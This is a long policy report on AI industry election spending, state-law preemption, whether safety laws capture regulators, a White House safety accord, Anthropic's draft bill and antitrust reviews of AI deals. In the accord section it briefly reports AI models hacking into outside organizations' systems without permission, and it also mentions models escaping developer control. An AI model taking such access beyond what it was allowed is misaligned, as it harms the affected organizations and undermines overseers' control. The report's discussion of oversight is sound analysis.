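Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. The morning after the election, White put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Stan gives $4.8 million and Citation Needed $5.2 million, probably because White's first count missed some late spending.

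White's list of competitive races decided by that morning includes losses for AI groups on both sides of the regulation debate. The Alliance for a Better Future in the table is a conservative group, and the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules.

| Race | AI group | Spending | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | No |
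| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million for Mike Rogers | No |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins | No |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout | Yes |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Yes |
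| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | No |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | No |

About $7.6 million of this $9.1 million went to the losing side. Like the easy wins, these losses are poor evidence of how much money matters, because every losing candidate in the table was a Republican in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Republicans in close races would have struggled with or without AI money. The spending may also have given opponents an issue to campaign on, as it did for Andrews. That same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

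AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to Stan. Larger figures from other sources count different money. Quartz reports $265 million that the industry had committed. The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies and donors gave to political groups, including nonprofits. White's $250 million includes both AI and crypto money. In the competitive races White counted, crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on losing sides, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race.

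Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left.

### The fight over state AI laws

Many AI companies mainly ask for federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. A developer that sells the same model in 50 states would rather follow one set of rules than 50. State laws matter more than usual in AI because Congress has passed no general AI law.

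Republicans first tried to block state AI regulation in 2025, when they added a ten-year moratorium on it to President Trump's large tax and spending bill. OpenAI and Google supported the moratorium and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Minkin, who writes for Issue One, calculated that eight of the largest technology companies spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in the first half of that year, while Congress was considering the ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

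Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again. In December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court.

A president cannot repeal a state law, although Issue One calls the order a moratorium. A state law stays in force until the task force persuades a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing more. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

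The more serious proposals in Congress to override state AI laws now offer something in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override those laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

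Three years is much shorter than the ten the Senate rejected, and a Democratic co-author makes the draft harder to dismiss as an industry project. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI, told CNBC that there was "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing," but said that many Democrats had backed a federal minimum standard in a children's privacy bill. Such a standard would let states set stricter rules, which most of the industry does not want. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said that overriding state laws would be the foundation of "anything we do."

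Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December, but the industry could still get one under the coming Democratic majorities. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Both election networks could claim some credit for such a law, depending on how strict it was and what it left to the states.

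### Can losing money still change votes?

A donor on the losing side of one election can still influence politicians who won others. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that political committees spend partly to send a message to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushes AI rules without consulting the industry will become a target, while Public First's was that anyone who leads such a push can expect help.

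In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan modeled this kind of threat, in which an interest group influences a politician by threatening to fund an opponent. If the politician gives in, the group never has to pay, so public records of its contributions may reflect only a small part of its influence.

Suppose 100 legislators each see a 5 percent chance that sponsoring a strict AI bill would bring an $8 million campaign against them. Each of them expects, on average, $400,000 of hostile advertising:

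0.05 × $8 million = $400,000

Across all 100 legislators, that comes to $40 million, five times the cost of one real campaign. These numbers are invented, but they show how Leading the Future could have gained from attacking Bores even though it ended up with Lasher, who wants similar laws.

The threat is weaker if legislators also expect help. Bores's supporters spent more than $2 for every $1 that Leading the Future spent against him, so a legislator who supports safety rules might expect more spending for them than against them. By late June, super PACs that favored safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from groups that wanted lighter regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," but that is not true of election money.

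Legislators are still proposing AI rules. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. This is evidence against a broad chilling effect, but a frightened legislator might introduce a weaker bill, or introduce a strong one and let it die in committee. Researchers could look for such changes by comparing the bills proposed before and after the attack on Bores, especially bills from legislators who might face a serious primary challenge.

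Research on other industries gives stronger evidence that money buys meetings than that it buys laws. In a 2016 experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the people coming were campaign donors. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend those meetings. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed votes.

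Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They found little connection between which side had more resources and which side won. The greatest advantage was defending the existing policy, because a bill can fail at many points.

That finding fits the AI industry's record well. Preemption would change the law, and it has failed repeatedly despite heavy lobbying. Companies that oppose binding federal safety rules need only for Congress to do nothing, and so far it has passed no such rules. Money could be helping them, but it is hard to tell a bill that lobbyists stopped from one that would have failed anyway. Once a state law like the RAISE Act is in force, its opponents are the ones who need to change the law, and they have to win a repeal, a court case or a federal override.

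Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. The law was a victory for the crypto industry, though the spending may not have caused it. AI companies may find a similar victory harder to win because they disagree about regulation and fund opposing campaigns, and because the public is more wary of their product. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in another survey that Rogelberg cites, and lobbyists usually have more room to negotiate the details of a law when few voters are watching.

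## Whether safety rules restrain the largest developers or protect them

A company that cannot prevent regulation may still be able to shape it, and some rules can benefit a large company more than having no rules would. David Sacks and other critics of AI safety laws say this is already happening. To judge whether they are right, it helps to know how regulation can benefit the companies it covers and what these laws require.

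### How an industry gains from regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keep out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start in the United States since 1938.

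Voters rarely stop this because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $5 a year each, and five companies share the resulting $500 million equally. A customer has little reason to spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $5, while each company gains $100 million a year, enough to pay for many lobbyists.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 1983 that rules that profit some businesses often need supporters who sincerely believe in them. In his story of bootleggers and Baptists, both groups wanted a ban on liquor sales, and the Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for it. Marc Andreessen later applied the story to AI.

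In the 1970s, eastern American producers of high-sulfur coal found sincere allies in environmentalists. Power plants could meet limits on sulfur pollution by burning cleaner coal from western states, but both groups supported rules that in effect made new plants install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, whatever coal they burned. Western coal lost much of its advantage. The rules reduced pollution, but the eastern producers influenced how they did so. The details a company gets written into an AI law are therefore stronger evidence of capture than its support for the law.

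Regulators can also come to favor an industry because they learn about it mainly from the companies in it. The AI Now Institute points out that the US and British governments' AI safety institutes developed standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies training data. AI Now argues that the industry persuaded officials to coordinate regulation with industry experts.

Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* makes a similar complaint from the right. It attacks two former White House officials, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, for proposing that independent bodies, overseen by the government, audit AI developers. It argues that almost everyone qualified to do this works for the developers or for organizations they fund. The article goes too far in calling the proposal an Anthropic memo, since its main evidence is that Buchanan advises the company and that Ball's views resemble Anthropic's.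 But the shortage of independent auditors would be a problem no matter who proposed the audits.

These theories suggest four signs that a safety rule protects the largest developers:

- Small rivals have to pay the same fixed costs as large companies.
- Developers need a license, and the incumbents can influence who gets one.
- Penalties are too small, or enforcement too rare, to change what a large company does. The rule may then serve mainly to reduce pressure for a stronger one.
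- The rule removes stricter laws.

Weak enforcement is the most ambiguous of these. A weak law may just be the most that its sponsors could pass.

### What the existing laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models. All three laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

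| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Same thresholds as California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report incidents, as well as document them and have a copyright policy |
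| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; the power to fine began in August 2026 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX almost certainly meet both state thresholds. A startup that trained an equally large model but had little revenue would have lighter duties in California, and one that built an app on someone else's model would have none.

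The EU law covers more companies. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the law's threshold, including one from Mistral, a French developer much smaller than the American leaders. Developers of smaller general-purpose models also have some duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, though developers of open models are exempt from some of these.

### What compliance costs a smaller rival

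The thresholds correspond roughly to training costs. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A model at the state threshold therefore needs:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or about 69 million hours

At $2 an hour for each chip, that is about $140 million. A model at the EU threshold costs a tenth as much, about $14 million. These figures cover only the final training run, not researchers' salaries or failed experiments.

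Most of the cost of complying with the state laws is staff time. If a developer needed 20 full-time employees at $300,000 each, it would spend $6 million a year. That figure is hypothetical and probably high for a disclosure law. It is about 4 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run that SB 53 covers, and 1.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company with full duties. For a leading developer that spends $10 billion a year on its models, it would add 0.06 percent to costs.

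Critics are right that the burden is heavier on the smaller company, but a cost of $6 million, or 1.2 percent of its revenue, seems unlikely to keep anyone out of a market where training costs more than $100 million. Even five times that cost would be 6 percent of revenue. The EU threshold is a greater concern, because $6 million would be 43 percent of the cost of a $14 million training run. EU duties are also more demanding, since they include testing and security.

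This worry has a European precedent. The General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in 2018, applies to businesses of every size. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which outside technology vendors websites used before and after the law took effect. Within a week, sites had cut their use of vendors by 15 percent for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent and the shares of Google and Facebook grew. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising vendors. California and New York mostly avoid this problem by exempting small companies.

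### How much the laws restrain

SB 53 requires no license and allows stricter state laws, but it stops cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic AI risks. Its main weakness is the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Each developer also writes its own safety framework, so the largest companies mostly decide what counts as safe.

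SB 53 makes the promises in developers' own safety frameworks enforceable. Before the law, a developer that broke one would mostly have risked its reputation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied it. The law is a mild restraint on the largest developers and gives them little protection from competitors.

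The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul's changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

Industry pressure weakened New York's law in ways that helped the largest developers, but the changes also helped some newcomers and did not make the law a barrier to entry. The earlier version covered any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The final version uses revenue instead, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue is exempt from the main duties. The law also creates an office, funded by fees on the large developers, that can write further rules.

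The EU law could restrain the largest developers much more. A 3 percent fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. The main uncertainty is whether the Commission will use these powers, which it has had only since August.

The EU law is also the most likely of the three to burden smaller competitors, and developers had more influence over its details. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply with the law. Independent experts wrote it, and about 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners took part, but the model developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticized this as privileged access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter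 on safety and security.

In the United States, the greater threat to these rules may come from the federal government. The administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and has tied federal grants to its review of those laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. A state could then have a financial reason to weaken a law that no judge has struck down.

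### The White House accord

The administration responded to a summer of AI safety failures with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train models, did not sign.

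Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight at each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
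3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The board committee could be especially useful because managers do not always act on warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If directors heard directly from an auditor, it would be harder for managers to hide such concerns from them.

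But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He reasoned that they would behave because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. That is some incentive, but they had the same incentive during the summer's failures. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission.

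The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, officials met the companies and announced some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise for the board committees is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

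The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on December 31 and keep every promise that has a deadline before the auditor had examined any models. The companies also choose their own auditors.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that oversees all this. One of its vice chairs is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the AI investor Andreessen Horowitz. Theories of regulatory capture predict this kind of connection, though Kupor's old job does not show that he favors the industry.

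The accord imposes no costs on small rivals and overrides no state law. So far, it restrains the signatories only through their own promises. It would protect them if Congress accepted it in place of a law, and they disagree with some officials about whether Congress should. Amodei called the accord only "a start." Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, which Basu interprets as a sign that Sacks considers the job done.

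The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord allows its measures to become law. If that happens, smaller developers may have to follow standards that six of the largest AI companies wrote without them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill angered many safety advocates who usually consider the company an ally.

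Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, as Stanciuc reported.

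The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of enabling a $100 billion cyberattack. The expected loss is:

0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion

That is twice the bill's damage threshold, but a judge might reasonably say that an attack with a 2 percent chance of happening is not imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points to further obstacles to blocking a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators who had examined the model. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, noted that the draft bill did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

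Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). But they would not need a license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

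An experiment in India supports him. Factories in the state of Gujarat hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, which gave those auditors the same conflict of interest that the accord's auditors have. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and checked for accuracy. They were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings, but Congress could assign and pay evaluators in the same way.

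The draft would also override provisions on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports in SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. States could still protect children and civil rights but could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought the bill would probably make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could strengthen the rules.

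Hashim considers the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, a month after publishing their first draft. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws, but it has standards for evaluators and makes it easier to block a model. He thinks Anthropic's version has better provisions on security, on models that escape control, and on the use of AI to automate AI research.

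At first Anthropic stood by the bill. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Within a few days Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, conceded that the language on state laws was not precise enough and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his reply at length and disputes most of it:

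- **State laws.** Cimino said Congress should override them only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that states should keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left states unrestricted. Mowshowitz answers that this draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.
- **Blocking models.** Cimino wanted a court that could act quickly, as courts already can over dangerous workplaces, with enough proof required to prevent abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterward, because some AI disasters could not be undone.
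- **Damage thresholds.** Cimino said they came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Anthropic had reason to fear abuse, since the government had forced it to take models offline in June. It could sincerely want safety rules and also want a court to review White House decisions. But the draft went much further than that. A court could review a block promptly without deciding the matter anew, and fear of an arbitrary president does not explain why evaluators should need no qualifications.

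The bill clearly shows two of the signs of regulatory capture, weak enforcement and the removal of stricter laws. But it would have made audits cheap and auditors plentiful, which does not fit the theory that Anthropic wants to burden startups with compliance work. It would have protected Anthropic mainly from regulators, and most of its largest competitors would have had the same protection.

### Why developers support some rules and fight others

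Three of the largest developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill they should have welcomed if safety laws were valuable barriers to entry. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued developers whose models caused serious harm. Anthropic opposed an early version, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of an amended one "likely outweigh its costs," though it said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

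Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but 15 months later OpenAI was fighting a narrow safety bill. The AI Now Institute sees this as proof that the industry's talk of regulation was insincere. Large developers' considerable efforts against the bill are also hard to reconcile with the view that every safety law benefits them.

SB 53 replaced most of SB 1047's requirements with disclosure rules and met much milder opposition. Anthropic endorsed it. The leading developers already published safety frameworks and reports on their models, so the law required little that they weren't already doing.

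An executive order from June 2026 followed a similar course. An early draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to certain advanced models before developers shared them with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allowed up to 30 days, and Defense One headlined its report *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then praised the order.

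Large developers have generally accepted rules that make them disclose what they already do, and resisted rules that would let someone else stop a model or sue over it. This mostly reflects a company's ordinary self-interest in less regulation, rather than the behavior Stigler's theory describes, in which companies seek more regulation to keep competitors out.

His theory could still apply to licensing. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful models. No American law has created one, though Amodei's November proposals would come close. Licensing could protect today's leading developers if newcomers had to pass tests that those developers had designed. They would find it much harder to use the agency this way if it wrote its own tests and could pay enough to hire people who understood them.

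## What competition law can reach

Competition authorities can use existing law to act against large AI developers and their suppliers. They can stop mergers, punish dominant companies that shut out rivals, and forbid harmful agreements between competitors. To use each power, they must prove specific facts, which is often harder in AI than the industry's size suggests.

### The three main tools

Merger control lets an agency stop a deal before it does harm. In the US, the government must convince a court that the effect of an acquisition "may be substantially to lessen competition," the test in the Clayton Act of 1914. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) apply similar tests, but can block a merger themselves and leave the companies to appeal. If the merging companies are direct competitors, US agencies presume harm when the deal adds more than 100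 points to the HHI of a highly concentrated market. If they sell different things, the HHI doesn't change, so the agency has to explain how the merged company could hurt its rivals and why it would want to.

Bans on abuse of dominance apply to a company's conduct with or without a merger. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, requires proof that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept this power by excluding rivals, not just by having a better product. The EU standard is easier to meet because a market share above 50 percent usually creates a presumption of dominance, and unfairly high prices can count as abuse.

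Antitrust cases can take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. The judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. By then chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, so he extended his ban on exclusive distribution deals to Gemini.

European authorities can act faster by ordering a company to stop while they investigate. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would keep general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT off WhatsApp's business service, while its own assistant stayed in the app. The terms are one of the clearest examples so far of alleged foreclosure in AI. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend them in December, before they had taken full effect.

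Bans on agreements between competitors apply even to companies that don't dominate their market. Two small bakeries that fix the price of bread break the law even if they sell only 1 percent of the bread in town. But whoever brings the case has to prove that the companies agreed, because competitors may lawfully make the same decision independently.

### Duties for the largest platforms

The EU and the UK can also impose ongoing duties on very large platforms, so regulators don't have to prove harm in each case. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers," usually because a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and its owner is very large. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaks the rules up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

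The EU's Digital Markets Act has no separate category for generative AI, so the Commission has approached AI through services the act already covers. In January 2026 it began to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and to consider whether chatbot companies should be able to obtain Google's search data. In November 2025 it had opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. The act's usual thresholds fit cloud companies badly because one business customer may run software that serves millions of people.

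In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in an activity where the company has substantial and entrenched power, and then write rules for that company alone. It gave Google this status for search in October 2025. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry had recommended that the agency consider giving Amazon and Microsoft the same status in cloud computing.

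These powers are better suited to regulating Google, Microsoft and Amazon than OpenAI or Anthropic. They could also help the independent developers, which need access to phones, search data and cloud services that the older companies control.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). The two companies are in different businesses, so any case against the deal would probably rest on foreclosure.

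Lawyers distinguish input foreclosure, in which a company withholds something its rivals need, from customer foreclosure, in which it cuts off their access to buyers. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, uses both ideas to describe how companies that dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems could win in AI even if others had better products.

The main worry about Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face is that it could make it harder for rival chipmakers to reach buyers. AMD, for example, needs developers to try open models on its chips, and many developers get both the models and the software to run them from Hugging Face. Nvidia could make new models work first and best on its own chips, and make versions for other chips harder to find. Justice Department officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use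 it to hurt rivals, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia would have a financial motive. Hugging Face's annual revenue is only about $150 million, while Nvidia's is more than $200 billion. If Nvidia keeps about 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, it could make up for losing every dollar that Hugging Face earns by selling this much more:

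$150 million / 0.7 = about $214 million

That is roughly 0.1 percent of its revenue. But Nvidia is paying 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, and driving users away would waste the purchase. Subtle favoritism is therefore a more realistic danger than open exclusion, and harder for a regulator to detect.

Nvidia's ability to shut out rivals is less certain. Developers can publish the same model files on other websites, and competitors could copy much of Hugging Face's software because it is open source. They would have more trouble attracting the many developers who look for models on Hugging Face first. Nvidia can also argue that it profits when more people use open models of any kind, since most of them run on its chips.

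Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face's platform open, and EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports Nvidia's assurance that Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers. A regulator can enforce such a promise only if it becomes part of a formal settlement or a condition of approval. Even then, the regulator would have to check technical details for years, such as how quickly support for an AMD chip arrives.

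Nvidia had earlier tried to buy Arm, which designs the basic blueprints for many processors, and similarly promised to keep licensing them to everyone. The FTC sued anyway in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's technology to undermine its competitors, and Nvidia abandoned the $40 billion purchase two months later.

In Europe, ten civil society organizations have asked competition authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal. Bologa quotes their warning that Europe could go from depending on other companies' models to depending on Nvidia's chips. European officials are already looking at Nvidia's promise of neutrality, but the Commission may have no right to review the purchase.

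### Why Brussels may have no say

The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have revenue of more than €250 million in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about €130 million. An alternative test lowers the threshold to €100 million but adds conditions on sales in individual countries. Hugging Face would need to earn more than three quarters of its revenue in the EU to reach that lower threshold.

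Revenue thresholds spare regulators from reviewing thousands of minor deals, but they work badly for a young company that matters because of its users and its potential to grow. Some countries therefore also consider the purchase price. Germany can review deals worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there, even when its revenue is low.

A national authority with the right to review a deal can ask the Commission to take over. This happened when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software divides work among AI chips. The deal fell below the EU thresholds for review, but Italian law lets the competition authority call in some smaller deals that may threaten competition. The authority used that power and referred the case to the Commission, which approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024.

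Nvidia went to court anyway to challenge the Commission's right to review the deal. In September 2024 the EU's highest court had ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that the Commission cannot accept a referral from a country that lacks the power to review the deal itself. Italy formally had that power, but Nvidia objects that such open-ended powers leave companies unable to know in advance which deals need approval.

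The EU court is due to rule on December 16, 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review a large company's purchase of Hugging Face or another small company. If Nvidia loses, the Commission could still review such purchases, but only if a country with the necessary powers used them.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Nvidia made another large deal without formally buying a company. In this $20 billion deal, it licensed technology from Groq, a competing startup that designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's top executives. In September 2026, the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had set up the deal this way to avoid a merger review, as Stan recounts.

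US companies must notify the government before they buy shares or assets worth more than about $134 million, and then wait while officials decide whether to investigate. Hiring people doesn't count as buying an asset, and a non-exclusive technology license usually doesn't either, though an exclusive license can.

The notification rules forbid companies to design a deal to escape them, but the penalty, a little over $50,000 a day, is small for a company of Nvidia's size. Over a full year it comes to about $19 million, less than 0.1 percent of $20 billion. The government can also challenge an unreported deal under the Clayton Act, which is a more serious threat. But by then the engineers may have worked for the buyer for months, and a judge cannot order them back to their old jobs.

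British and German authorities both concluded that Microsoft's 2024 deal to hire most of Inflection AI's staff amounted to a merger, even though Microsoft did not buy the company. Neither stopped the deal. The German authority found that Inflection did too little business in Germany to fall under its merger law, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did not expect the deal to reduce competition substantially.

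### How the partnership reviews ended

The British agency reviewed more of the early AI partnerships than any other authority. It had to decide whether two companies had "ceased to be distinct," which can happen without a full takeover if one gains material influence over the other's policy. Its decisions mostly ended there:

| Deal | CMA decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | No merger to review, May 2024 | Microsoft did not gain material influence |
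| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | It was a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No merger to review, September 2024 | Anthropic's British revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | No merger to review, November 2024 | Google did not gain material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No merger to review, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

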